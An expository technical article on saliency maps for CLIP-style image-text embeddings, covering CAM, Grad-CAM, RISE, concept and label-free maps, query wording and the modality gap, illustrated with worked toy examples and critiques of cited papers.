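# Saliency maps for open-vocabulary vision-language embeddings: explaining concepts beyond a model's trained classes

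## Saliency maps, vision backbones and shared image-text embeddings

A saliency map is a heatmap with the same height and width as the image it is laid over. Its bright areas mark the regions that matter for one output of a neural network. People use saliency maps to check image models. If the map for "cow" is bright over the grass and dark over the animal, the classifier has probably learned the wrong cue.

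For years, saliency maps explained a model's output for a class, one of the fixed labels it had learned to predict. Networks that place images and sentences in the same vector space make it possible to produce a map for nearly any phrase. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Giulivi and Boracchi (2024), in *Concept Visualization*, argue that models built on CLIP need such maps because class maps leave a substantial part of the encoded information unexplained. Whether a phrase's map also explains a model built on CLIP is a harder question, and the answer depends on how that model uses CLIP.

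### Backbone and head

An image classifier usually has two parts, which together make up the end-task model. The backbone is a large pretrained network that turns an image into a vector, called the embedding. The head is a small trained part that turns the embedding into one score per class. Engineers train a backbone once, on a very large collection of images, and then reuse it with many different heads.

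*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes replacing the pretraining head with a new layer of D × K weights, where D is the length of the embedding and K is the number of classes in the new task. In the paper's smallest model, D is 768, so a cat-or-dog classifier needs 768 × 2 = 1,536 head weights, compared with 86 million parameters in the backbone. Some builders train the whole network on the new task, while others freeze the backbone and train only the head. In both cases, each of the two outputs is a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in the embedding.

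### A map explains one number

Every saliency method estimates how the parts of an image affect a single number that the network computes. Three older methods illustrate this, and they differ in how much of the network they need access to.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping, or CAM. It applies to convolutional networks, whose last convolutional layer outputs a stack of feature maps: coarse grids, each with high values where some visual pattern occurs. Write $f_k(p)$ for the value of feature map $k$ at grid position $p$. The network adds up each feature map over all positions, and the head multiplies each total by a weight $w_k^c$ for class $c$. Since the order of the two sums makes no difference, the class score $S_c$ splits up by position:

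$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_p f_k(p) = \sum_p M_c(p), \qquad \text{where } M_c(p) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(p)$$

The grid $M_c$, enlarged to the size of the image, is the saliency map.

Two classes can have different maps for the same image because their head weights differ. In a 2 × 2 example, one feature map has a 4 in the top left cell and zeros elsewhere, and a second has a 1 and a 3 in the bottom row and zeros above. If the head's weights for "cat" are 1 and −0.5, the cat map has 4 and 0 in the top row and −0.5 and −1.5 in the bottom row. If the weights for "dog" are −0.5 and 1, the dog map has −2 and 0 in the top row and 1 and 3 in the bottom row. Each map's cells add up to its class score, which is 2 for both classes, but the cat map is highest at the top left and the dog map is highest at the bottom right. Zhou and colleagues show the same effect in a photograph of a domed building, where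 the map for "dome" covers the round upper part and the map for "palace" covers the flat lower part.

CAM works only if the summed feature maps feed straight into the output layer, so Zhou and colleagues had to retrain well-known networks with some layers removed. In most cases, this lowered classification performance by one or two percentage points.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, got rid of this restriction by replacing the head weights with gradients. A gradient, here, is the rate at which the class score $y^c$ changes when one cell of a feature map $A^k$ changes slightly. Averaging over all $Z$ cells gives one weight per feature map, and the weighted sum gives the saliency map:

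$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU function sets negative values to zero, leaving only evidence in favour of the class. In the toy network above, the score changes by $w_k^c$ for each unit of change in any cell of map $k$. The averaged gradient therefore equals the head weight $w_k^c$, and Grad-CAM returns the CAM map with its negative cells set to zero. The cat map then has only one nonzero cell, with a value of 4. Its cells no longer add up to the score of 2, so a Grad-CAM map shows where the positive evidence is but doesn't divide the score among the regions.

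Selvaraju and colleagues also point out that $y^c$ can be any differentiable output, including a word in a caption, not just a class score. Later work on text queries builds on this.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, need even less from the network. Their method treats it as a black box: hide random parts of the image, run the network on what is left, and record the score. The importance of a pixel $\lambda$ is the average score over the masks $M$ that leave this pixel visible:

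$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I \odot M)\,\big|\,M(\lambda)=1\big]$$

Here $I$ is the image, $f$ is the score and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Hiding each pixel independently would require too many samples, and tiny scattered changes can affect a network's score disproportionately. So Petsiuk and colleagues generate small random grids, enlarge them into smooth patches and shift them by a random amount. In their opening example, a standard network identifies a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" highlights the only black sheep.

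*Explaining by Removing* (2020), which restates many such methods in one framework, describes a RISE value as the mean prediction when a given pixel is included. An irrelevant pixel therefore receives the average score under masking, and zero has no special meaning on a RISE map. Suppose an image has two halves, and the score is 0.8 whenever the left half is visible and 0.2 whenever it isn't. Over the four equally likely masks, the left half receives an importance of 0.8, while the right half, which has no effect on the score, receives (0.8 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.5.

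CAM, then, needs a head with weights. Grad-CAM needs an output that one can differentiate, and RISE needs only an output.

### Images and sentences in one space

CLIP's output is not tied to a fixed list of classes. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, using 500,000 search terms to cover a broad range of subjects. They then trained an image encoder and a text encoder together, with both producing vectors of the same length.

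Each training step embeds a batch of N images and their N captions, then computes the similarity of every image with every caption. It adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N mismatched pairs. The model thus learns to pick the right caption for each image from those in the batch, and the right image for each caption. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so one step covers more than a billion pairs. They had first tried to predict the words of the caption, but found that matching whole captions was several times more efficient.

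The image-text score is the cosine of the angle between an image embedding and a text embedding, also called their cosine similarity. To compute it, the two vectors are multiplied coordinate by coordinate, and the sum of the products is divided by both lengths. If an image has the embedding (2, 1, 2) and the text "a dog" has (1, 2, 2), the products are 2, 2 and 4, which add up to 8. Each vector has length 3, so the score is 8/9, or about 0.89. For "a car" at (2, −2, −1), the products are 4, −2 and −2, so the score is 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, but the arithmetic is the same.

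Small differences in similarity can matter a lot. During training, CLIP multiplies the similarities by a learned factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, before turning them into probabilities. At the cap, if one caption's similarity is 0.05 higher than another's, the odds in its favor are about 150 to 1.

Radford and colleagues classify images without further training by embedding the class names as text and picking the one that scores highest against the image. On ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, this matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, which was trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. The text encoder's embedding of a phrase in effect replaces the trained weights in an ordinary classifier's head, and the image-text score replaces the class score.

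A saliency method can explain an image-text score as it would any other model output. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026) contains a simple version, which computes how much a small change in each pixel changes the score, takes the absolute value, blurs the result and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. The texts are long descriptions, such as one of a weathered road, that no classifier has as a label. The rescaling may mislead, since the brightest pixel in the map gets a 1 however low the score was.

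CLIP's training also contains no information about where objects are in an image. It compares whole images with whole captions, so any ability the network has to locate a dog in a picture is a by-product.

### Patch tokens and the class token

Many of these encoders are vision transformers, the architecture that Dosovitskiy and colleagues proposed. A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares. For example, it can cut an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 14 × 14 = 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels. The network turns each square into a vector, the patch token, and adds information about its position. It also adds one extra vector, the class token, which corresponds to no square and, despite its name, to no particular class. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every token take in information from all the others. At the end, the class token represents the whole image, and the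 head, or in CLIP the projection into the shared space, takes only this vector as input.

Patch tokens can be drawn as a map because each has a place on the image grid. But after a dozen layers of attention, a patch token also holds information from elsewhere in the image, so the assumption that it describes its own square has to be checked. A common adaptation of Grad-CAM relies on this assumption. It drops the class token, arranges the remaining tokens in their 14 × 14 grid and treats the tokens' coordinates as feature maps. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, list six places inside a transformer layer where these "feature maps" could be taken, each with a different meaning. They reviewed 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers and found that most don't fully explain how they did it. Two heatmaps labelled "Grad-CAM"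 may therefore come from different calculations.

### Class, concept and query

Papers in this area use the terms "class", "concept" and "query" loosely. A class is an output of the end-task model, such as "cat" in a cat-or-dog classifier. A concept is anything one can ask about, such as "feline" or "rust". A query is the text that the text encoder embeds to represent the concept. Selvaraju and colleagues write of "any target concept" but give the score for "dog", a class, as an example. Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, computes "class-conditional" maps with CLIP from text prompts, although CLIP has no classes.

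The difference between concept and query matters in practice because one concept can have several queries, each with its own embedding and so potentially its own saliency map. Giulivi and Boracchi take their concepts from WordNet, a lexical database of English, whose entry for the ordinary car lists the words "car", "auto", "machine" and "motorcar" together with a definition. Any of these five could be the query, and the map for "machine" could easily highlight something other than a car.

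A class map is a saliency map for a trained class, and a concept map is one for any text query, including a query that names a class. Some heatmaps are neither. *SAGE* (2026) uses three backbones to pick out image regions for a question-answering model. The CLIP map is computed by comparing each patch token with the text, so it changes with the question. The maps from a plain vision transformer and from DINOv3, a backbone trained only on images, don't depend on the question.

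### Two measures

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 10 × 10 pixels that overlap in a 5 × 10 strip share 50 pixels and cover 150, so their IoU is 0.33. Schneider turns each saliency map into a box, compares it with a hand-drawn box, and reports results at IoU thresholds of 0.30 and 0.50. The two boxes in the example would meet only the lower threshold.

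AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If a model gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two images with a dog, and 0.6 and 0.1 to two without, the dog image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

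### Encoders after CLIP

CLIP is no longer the strongest encoder of its kind. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of encoders from Google DeepMind, trained on a collection of 10 billion images with texts in 109 languages. These encoders learn to judge whether each pairing of image and text matches, instead of picking the match from several options as CLIP does. At the same model size and image resolution (ViT-B/16 at 224 pixels), SigLIP 2 classifies 78.2% of ImageNet images correctly from class names alone, against 68.3% for CLIP. In the last fifth of training, Tschannen and colleagues add losses that improve the patch tokens, which CLIP's loss does not train directly.

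SigLIP 2 also has no class token. Instead, a small attention layer with a learned probe vector combines the patch tokens into the image embedding (*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, 2026), so a method written for CLIP's class token must be adapted to run on SigLIP 2.

A stronger encoder can give worse maps. In *TIPSv2*, also from Google DeepMind, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well patch tokens match text by labelling every region of an image from class names and averaging the IoU over the classes. The largest model of their previous generation, TIPS, scored 11.4% on one standard dataset, while a smaller model trained to imitate it scored 33.5%, even though the larger model did better on the other tasks. Part of the cause was a training loss that covered only the patches hidden from the network. When Cao and colleagues extended it to all patches, the large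 model's score rose from 3.5% to 17.6% on a harder dataset.

A separate line of work starts from backbones trained without text, such as DINOv2 and DINOv3, and connects them to language afterwards. *DINOde* (2026) compares several of these methods, including dino.txt and Talk2DINO, with methods that work on CLIP. Research on explanation has been slower to move beyond CLIP. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) shows heatmaps for both CLIP and SigLIP 2, but Schneider ran all seven methods in her comparison on versions of CLIP, and Giulivi and Boracchi also used CLIP. Their results are for a 2021 model and may not carry over to an encoder with better patch tokens or no class token.

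## Why class maps leave much of an embedding unexplained

Giulivi and Boracchi argue for concept maps using a hypothetical classifier with a CLIP backbone and two classes, cat and dog. They argue that it would probably label a photograph of a tiger "cat" because CLIP gives cats and tigers similar embeddings. A class map for "cat" can show which parts of the photograph raised the cat score. It can't show what Giulivi and Boracchi consider the explanation, that cats and tigers are both felines, because "feline" is not one of the classes. They did not train or test this classifier, so the example illustrates their argument but is not evidence for it.

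The argument has four steps:

1. A saliency map explains one output of a model.
2. An end-task model has no outputs except its classes.
3. The embedding inside it distinguishes much more than those classes.
4. Class maps therefore leave a substantial portion of the embedding unexplained.

An end-task model outputs only its classes, but a saliency method can also explain a number computed from an inner layer. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) made the same complaint about class maps two years earlier, in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, and solved the problem this way. Their example is a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. To get a map for an eleventh class, they propose collecting a few pictures of it, embedding them with the trained network, and explaining the similarity between the test image's embedding and those of the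 pictures. They also used text queries with CLIP, and mapped both "zebra" and "stripes" in a photograph of zebras. Giulivi and Boracchi's claim that their method is the first to give maps for any concept is therefore hard to defend.

### Counting the directions

How much of the embedding a class map leaves out depends on the head, and for a linear head one can count it. The version of CLIP in Giulivi and Boracchi's experiments produces embeddings $h$ of 512 numbers. With a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ for each class, the head answers "cat" when

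$$(w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{dog}})\cdot h + (b_{\text{cat}} - b_{\text{dog}}) > 0$$

Only the part of $h$ along the difference vector $w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{dog}}$ affects the decision. Adding any vector perpendicular to it changes neither the predicted class nor the two class probabilities. In a 512-dimensional space, 511 mutually perpendicular directions therefore have no effect on the output.

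Suppose a toy embedding has three coordinates, which stand for cat-likeness versus dog-likeness, size, and stripes, and the tiger's embedding is (2, 4, 5). Let the weights be (1, 1, 0) for "cat" and (−1, 1, 0) for "dog", with no constant terms. The cat score is 2 + 4 = 6 and the dog score is −2 + 4 = 2. If the stripes coordinate drops to 0, both scores stay the same. If the size coordinate drops from 4 to 1, both scores fall by 3 and the margin between them is still 4. So a map for the cat score could mark pixels that contribute only to size, although size has no effect on the decision. A map for the margin would leave those pixels out.

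With $C$ classes, the decision depends on at most $C - 1$ directions in the embedding. A ten-class head on the same 512 numbers therefore leaves at least 503 directions without effect, but a head for the 1,000 ImageNet classes could depend on all 512. On a ResNet-50, whose embedding has 2,048 numbers, the same 1,000 classes leave at least 1,049 directions without effect. The argument is strongest when there are few classes and the embedding is large, as in the tiger example.

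The count also assumes that the head uses the embedding without rescaling it. If the builder first rescales every embedding to length 1, a change in one coordinate affects all the others. In the toy example, removing the stripes would then raise the margin from 0.60 to 0.89, though the answer would still be "cat". Even if the stripes direction has no effect on the head's output, the pixels that form a tiger's stripes may still have one, since they may well influence the other coordinates too.

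The number of unused directions also doesn't measure how much information they hold, since many of the 511 might barely vary from one image to the next. *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) provides some evidence that unused directions can hold a lot of information. Many backbones that learn without labels are trained with an extra layer on top, the projection head, which engineers later remove. If this layer is linear, one can isolate the part of the embedding that it maps to zero, which has no direct influence on the training loss. Classification using that part alone was nearly as accurate as with the full embedding. It was more accurate than classification using the projection head's output on every dataset except ImageNet, where it was still well above chance. A projection head differs from a cat-or-dog head, but the experiment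 makes it plausible that an embedding holds a lot of information in directions that a given layer does not use.

### Two meanings of "unexplained"

"Unexplained" here can mean information that has no effect on the decision, like the stripes in the toy example, or information that would explain why the tiger ends up on the cat side of the boundary. In the toy example, the first coordinate holds that explanatory information, but what the coordinate stands for is an open question.

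Giulivi and Boracchi's phrase about a substantial portion of the embedding fits the 511 directions, but their tiger example fits the other meaning. The 511 directions can't explain the answer "cat", because changing the embedding along them wouldn't change the answer. Anything that explains it must lie at least partly along the one remaining direction. So the count supports the claim that class maps miss most of the embedding, but not the claim that "feline" explains the mistake.

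"Feline" is a reasonable guess. Dogs are not felines, so the word's vector probably points partly along the difference between the cat and dog weights. But fur, whiskers, pointed ears or a pose common in cat photographs could also put a tiger on the cat side. A feline map that is bright over the tiger shows that CLIP associates those pixels with the word. A separate test is needed to find out whether the decision depends on that association, such as changing the concept and seeing whether the answer changes.

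Giulivi and Boracchi go further, concluding that because their method works for any concept, it can explain "the entirety of the information encoded in CLIP's latent representation". That doesn't follow, because each concept map still explains only one number per query, and anything in the embedding that nobody thinks to query remains unexplained. Their experiments used a vocabulary of about 7,000 WordNet entries for physical objects and their broader categories.

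### Reasons to look past the decision

If 511 directions make no difference to the answer, an explanation of the answer can leave them out. I think this objection is correct for a single decision by a fixed model, and the algebra supports it. An explanation of that decision that mentioned the toy tiger's stripes would be wrong.

 The reasons for examining the rest of the embedding come from outside that one decision.

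One reason is that models receive images unlike those they were trained on. *ViM* (Wang, Li et al., 2022) gives the example of a classifier that confidently labels a crab as "clapping", although its training set contained nothing related to crabs. The paper also describes earlier work in which researchers drastically altered images while changing the embedding only in directions that don't affect the class scores. The resulting images looked like nothing in the training set, but the classifier's confidence stayed the same.

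The part of the embedding that doesn't affect the scores can help detect such cases. One measure that Wang and colleagues discuss divides the length of the part that does affect the scores by the length of the whole embedding. The toy tiger's scores depend on the coordinates 2 and 4 but not on the 5, so its value is √20/√45, or about 0.67. A house cat at (3, 1, 0) gets 1. The tiger's lower value marks it as unusual, even though both get the same label. In a test on a network trained on ImageNet, this measure separated ImageNet images from photographs of textures with an AUROC of 95.5%, better than the methods that used only class scores or probabilities. It did worse on photographs of plants and animals, which differ more subtly from ImageNet's classes.

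Wang and colleagues' method combines the class scores with a related quantity, the part of the embedding that lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data. It reached an average AUROC of 90.9% on four datasets, against 86.6% for the best alternative. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) also attributes the usefulness of this quantity to information missing from the class scores. But the method produces only one number per image. It flags the tiger as unfamiliar without identifying the stripes as the reason, which a concept map might do.

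Another reason is that many heads share one backbone. A head that separates striped from plain animals would depend on the coordinate that doesn't affect the cat-or-dog head. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) similarly reports that classification, segmentation and depth estimation draw on different families of concepts in a DINO backbone.

Classifiers built on a shared backbone can also inherit its flaws. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) trained a COVID-19 classifier on chest X-ray embeddings from PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. But the images came from two collections, and in the more varied one the classifier wrongly flagged 40% of COVID-negative cases as positive. The researchers traced the similarity between pairs of embeddings to regions of the corresponding X-rays.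 They found that PubMedCLIP had placed COVID-positive images close together partly because the images shared text-like annotations.

The original CLIP had a similar weakness. It relied on a logo in the corner when matching two pictures of garbage trucks, and adding a logo to every test image lowered the accuracy of a truck classifier built on it from 85.0% to 80.5%. Unlike the toy tiger's stripes, these cues affect the class scores, so a class map might reveal them too. Examining the backbone is still useful because one finding applies to every head built on it.

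This matters most in an audit, where there may be no classification head yet. Kauffmann and colleagues needed neither class labels nor records of where the X-rays came from. They also found that CLIP responded mainly to faces in pictures of people holding fish, which is worth knowing before training a fish classifier. However, they recognised the faces and annotations by looking at the highlighted regions, without a text query. Their results are a reason to explain embeddings, but they don't show that concept maps are the best way to do it.

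### The same map for colour and for shape

Even when a class map marks the right region, it doesn't show which property of that region mattered. *TextCAM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bird classifier whose map highlights the beak. The classifier might depend on the beak's shape, colour or texture, and the map would look the same.

They demonstrated this with CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with simple objects. They rendered red and blue cubes and balls, passed the images through one frozen backbone, and trained two linear heads on the embeddings, one to tell cubes from balls and the other to tell red from blue. For a blue cube and a red ball, the two heads' Grad-CAM maps were nearly identical, and both covered the object.

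Class activation mapping computes a weighted sum of feature maps, so heads that use different features can produce the same map. Suppose one feature map has the value 4 at the ball's position because the ball is red, another has the value 3 there because it is round, and both are zero elsewhere. A colour head that uses only the first, with a weight of 1, produces a map with a single 4. A shape head that uses only the second, with the same weight, produces a map with a single 3, which is identical to the colour map after rescaling.

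TextCAM adds words to such a map. For each feature map, it collects the images that activate it most and least, embeds them with CLIP, and finds the direction $p_j$ that best separates the two groups. It then adds up these directions, using the feature map's average activation $a_j$ and its weight $w_j^c$ for the class:

$$T_c = \sum_j w_j^c\, a_j\, p_j$$

The explanation consists of the words whose text embeddings best match $T_c$. In the CLEVR experiment, Zhao and colleagues used a list of three colour words and three shape words. On 100 new images per head, the top word was always correct, a shape for the shape head and a colour for the colour head, even in scenes with yellow cylinders as distractors.

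The near-identical maps come from only two images, though the arithmetic suggests that the effect is general. In the test with the perfect score, the correct word was always the name of a class that the head had learned. The score therefore shows that TextCAM's words match the head's classes, but not that TextCAM can find a concept outside the class list, which the tiger example requires.

Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier for cubes, balls and cylinders on images where 90% of the objects of each shape had the same colour. They then zeroed the 175 of 2,048 embedding coordinates most useful for predicting colour. On test images with balanced colours, accuracy rose from 75.7% to 84.3%. TextCAM's words shifted from colours to shapes, while the Grad-CAM maps still highlighted the same places.

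Zhao and colleagues conclude that the change made the classifier less dependent on colour. But accuracy on images with the original colour bias rose almost as much, from 87.7% to 95.3%. The accuracy gap between the two sets shrank only from 12 points to 11, so the classifier may have kept much of its dependence on colour. The experiment better supports a different conclusion, that a model's behaviour can change while its maps don't.

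Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, found the same ambiguity in networks designed to keep different properties in separate coordinates. In simple drawings of shapes, a shape's edges indicate both its position and its size, so the maps for two coordinates may overlap even if the coordinates encode different things. On this dataset, stronger pressure to separate the properties made the maps more alike. Similarly, the concept maps for "red" and "ball" may both cover the red ball, with only the query to distinguish them.

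### Maps without a named concept

Another way to explain an embedding is to name no concept at all. Crabbé and van der Schaar start from a classifier and ask how to combine the maps for all its classes, with each map weighted by the class's probability. For most methods, this gives the same result as a single map for the weighted sum of the outputs. They then apply the same idea to an embedding $f(x)$, whose coordinates have no labels, by using the coordinates themselves as weights. The number to explain becomes

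$$g_x(\tilde{x}) = f(x)\cdot f(\tilde{x})$$

where $x$ is the original image and $\tilde{x}$ is an altered copy. The map shows which pixels keep the embedding close to what it was. With methods whose values add up to the output, the values on the map add up to the squared length of the embedding, apart from a constant baseline.

For the toy tiger, the squared length is 4 + 16 + 25 = 45. If hiding its flank removed only the stripes coordinate, $g_x$ would fall from 45 to 20 and the flank would be bright on the map, but neither class score would change. The coordinate that decides between cat and dog contributes only 4 of the 45. A label-free map therefore covers what class maps leave out, but it may have little to do with the decision.

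*RELAX* (Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues, 2021) masks an image at random, as RISE does, and measures the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the masked and original images. It scores each pixel by averaging this similarity over many masks, weighted by how visible the pixel was in each. It also estimates uncertainty from how much the similarity varies for each pixel. In a photograph with one bird in front and another in the background, the maps for three backbones all emphasised the front bird but differed on the other one.

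Wickstrøm and colleagues state that their 3,000 masks keep the error below 0.01 with a probability of 99%. By their own formula, 3,000 masks only guarantee an error below about 0.03 at that probability, and 0.01 would take about 26,500 masks. *REPEAT* (2024), which builds on RELAX, includes a new bound that requires fewer masks.

Label-free maps are useful for comparing backbones without first choosing a concept. Wickstrøm and colleagues note that two networks can be equally accurate on a task and still depend on different features. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared four networks trained on handwritten digits, three on different tasks that needed no labels and one as a classifier. The average correlations between the networks' maps ranged from 0.31 to 0.44, so the networks depended on partly different pixels in the same digits.

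But a label-free map reduces the whole embedding to one number, as a class map does with the part that matters for a class. Apart from scaling, all the maps discussed here explain a product $u \cdot f(\tilde{x})$ and differ in the vector $u$. For the cat-or-dog decision, $u$ is the difference between the two weight vectors. For a text query, it is the embedding of the text, and for a label-free map, it is the embedding of the image itself. The label-free map mixes everything the image contains, so it doesn't separate the stripes from the size.

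Lin and colleagues found that CLIP's label-free map for a landscape had high and low values scattered over both the mountain and the clouds, so it was unclear which mattered more. They also computed maps for the difference between two image-text scores, such as the score for "This is a photo of a dog" minus the score for the same sentence with "cat". In a picture with both animals, this map highlighted the dog. In the landscape, the maps highlighted the mountain or the clouds, depending on which score came first in the subtraction.

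Lin and colleagues also compared their method with RELAX on backbones trained without text. They revealed each image's pixels from most to least important according to each map, and recorded the probability that a classifier gave to a chosen class. For the image's own class, RELAX did reasonably well on ImageNet, averaging 0.396, against 0.269 for a random order and 0.456 for their method. For a different class, on CIFAR-10, RELAX scored 0.039, below the 0.070 of a random order, while their method reached 0.107. RELAX cannot take the other class into account, and the pixels it reveals first are probably those that identify the image's true class.

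A label-free map is a good place to start when nobody knows which concept to ask about, but a question about felines needs a vector that represents "feline". Lin and colleagues warn that such a vector is useless if the model has learned nothing about the concept, and they suggest checking for this before making the map.

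## How a phrase becomes a direction in an embedding

A concept map for "feline" needs a concept direction, a vector that represents "feline" in the embedding space. CLIP's text encoder produces one from any phrase. For a backbone without a text encoder, researchers can learn a mapping between its embeddings and text, or compute the direction from example images. The saliency method then uses this direction and can't correct it if it represents the wrong concept.

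### Wording the query

The shortest query is the concept's name alone, which may be ambiguous. "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, but the text encoder gives the word a single vector. Suppose this vector is (1, 1) in a toy space where the first coordinate represents the bird and the second represents the machine. Its cosine similarity is 0.71 with both a picture of the bird at (1, 0) and a picture of the machine at (0, 1), so the map for a harbour scene with both would highlight both. A real vector could be closer to the machine, and the map for a photograph of the bird might then be dark even though CLIP encodes the bird well.

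More words can settle the meaning. If "a crane, a kind of bird" has the embedding (3, 1), its similarity is 0.95 with the bird and 0.32 with the machine.

CLIP's training texts were captions, so people usually put the name into a caption-like template, such as "a photo of a crane". *Text2Concept* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) uses seven templates, including "a bad photo of the", "art of the" and one that places the object in a video game, and averages the seven vectors. The average keeps what the sentences share, while their differences partly cancel out. For a setting such as "in snow", it combines every template with each of ImageNet's 1,000 class names and averages the 7,000 vectors, so that the result isn't biased towards any one object. Using the word "object" instead of the class names gave similar results. Averaging doesn't help with "crane", though, because the word is equally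 ambiguous in all seven templates.

Giulivi and Boracchi use dictionary definitions instead. WordNet has separate entries for a road car and a railway car, so choosing an entry also chooses the meaning. But a definition also mentions other things. The road car's definition mentions wheels and an engine, and a definition of the bird that mentions marshes could make reeds and water brighter on the map.

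Giulivi and Boracchi tested definitions by using them to decide whether an image belonged to a broad category, such as fruit, or to a contrasting one, such as musical instruments. They scored each image by how highly the category's definition ranked among all the definitions in their vocabulary. Over six pairs of categories, the AUROC averaged 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 they got by comparing the image with training pictures of the category. When they also counted the definitions of subcategories, such as banana for fruit, and kept the best rank, the average rose to 0.96. They didn't test the names alone, so the experiment doesn't show that a definition is a better query than a word.

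A program can also choose the definition. *Visual Word Sense Disambiguation with CLIP through Dual-Channel Text Prompting* (2026) describes a method that embeds a phrase containing an ambiguous word, along with every WordNet definition of that word. It selects the definition most similar to the phrase and uses a weighted mix of the two vectors as the final query. This works only if CLIP places the phrase closest to the right definition.

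The wording also affects how high the scores are overall. According to *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* (2023), CLIP gives higher scores to more frequent words and to sentences of average length. The map for an uncommon bird name could therefore be dimmer than the map for "bird" simply because the name is less common.

Negation is harder to fix by rewording. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, put "not" in front of every entry in a vocabulary of 15,000 words and two-word phrases. The original and negated versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.87, an angle of about 30 degrees, whereas exact opposites would have a similarity of −1. Part of the 0.87 comes from a component that all text embeddings share, but the similarity was still 0.61 after they removed it. A map for "not a dog" will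 therefore probably look much like the map for "dog".

Antonyms don't point in opposite directions either. Across 71 pairs, the average similarity was 0.72. Removing the shared component lowered it to 0.14, which means the two words then point in nearly unrelated directions. Reversing the vector for "wet" therefore doesn't give the vector for "dry". To find the regions that count against "dog", it is safer to compute the map for "dog" and find its lowest values, or to subtract one score from another, as Lin and colleagues did with "dog" and "cat".

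### The modality gap

CLIP's image and text embeddings share a space but lie in separate cones, each around its own average direction. Researchers call this separation the modality gap. Bhalla and colleagues measured it on MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. Pairs of images had an average cosine similarity of about 0.3, as did pairs of captions, but the average between images and captions was close to zero.

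Suppose an embedding has three coordinates. The first is large for every image, the second is large for every text, and the third is positive for dogs and negative for cars. A dog photograph is at (3, 0, 1) and a car photograph at (3, 0, −1), while the text "dog" is at (0, 3, 1) and "car" at (0, 3, −1). The dog photograph has a similarity of 0.8 with the car photograph but only 0.1 with the word "dog". It still matches the right word, because its similarity with "car" is −0.1. But the scores are small, and the content makes up little of each vector.

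Mean-centring removes the gap by subtracting the average image embedding $\mu_{\text{img}}$ from every image embedding $z$, and the average text embedding $\mu_{\text{txt}}$ from every text embedding $t$. In the example, the averages are (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), so subtracting them leaves only the third coordinate. The dog photograph then has a similarity of 1 with "dog" and −1 with "car".

Written out, the product of the centred vectors shows what this does to a concept map:

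$$(z-\mu_{\text{img}})\cdot(t-\mu_{\text{txt}}) = z\cdot t \;-\; \mu_{\text{img}}\cdot t \;-\; z\cdot\mu_{\text{txt}} \;+\; \mu_{\text{img}}\cdot\mu_{\text{txt}}$$

Let $z$ be the embedding of one region. The term $\mu_{\text{img}}\cdot t$ is the query's average score over many images. Subtracting it corrects for queries that score high on everything, such as frequent words, but shifts the scores of all regions of a map equally. The term $z\cdot\mu_{\text{txt}}$ is the region's average score over many texts. It differs between regions, so subtracting it changes the pattern on the map and darkens regions that match every word fairly well. In practice, users also rescale each centred vector to length 1, which changes the pattern further.

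The averages have some content. When Bhalla and colleagues looked for the words that best described the average image, they got "flickr", "posed" and "pics", among others, and concluded that centring removes little besides the fact that the input is a photograph. But they computed this average from everyday photographs. Subtracting it from chest X-rays' embeddings would leave in whatever all X-rays have in common, so an average over X-rays would be better.

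### Backbones without a text encoder

Many backbones learn from images alone and can't embed a phrase. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) describes a simple way to connect them to CLIP, which is to run both networks on the same images and fit a linear layer that converts one network's embeddings into the other's. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, state the training objective. If $f(x)$ is the backbone's embedding of image $x$ and $E(x)$ is CLIP's, the aligner consists of the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ that minimise the average squared difference over $N$ images:

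$$\min_{W,b}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big\lVert W f(x)+b-E(x)\big\rVert^2$$

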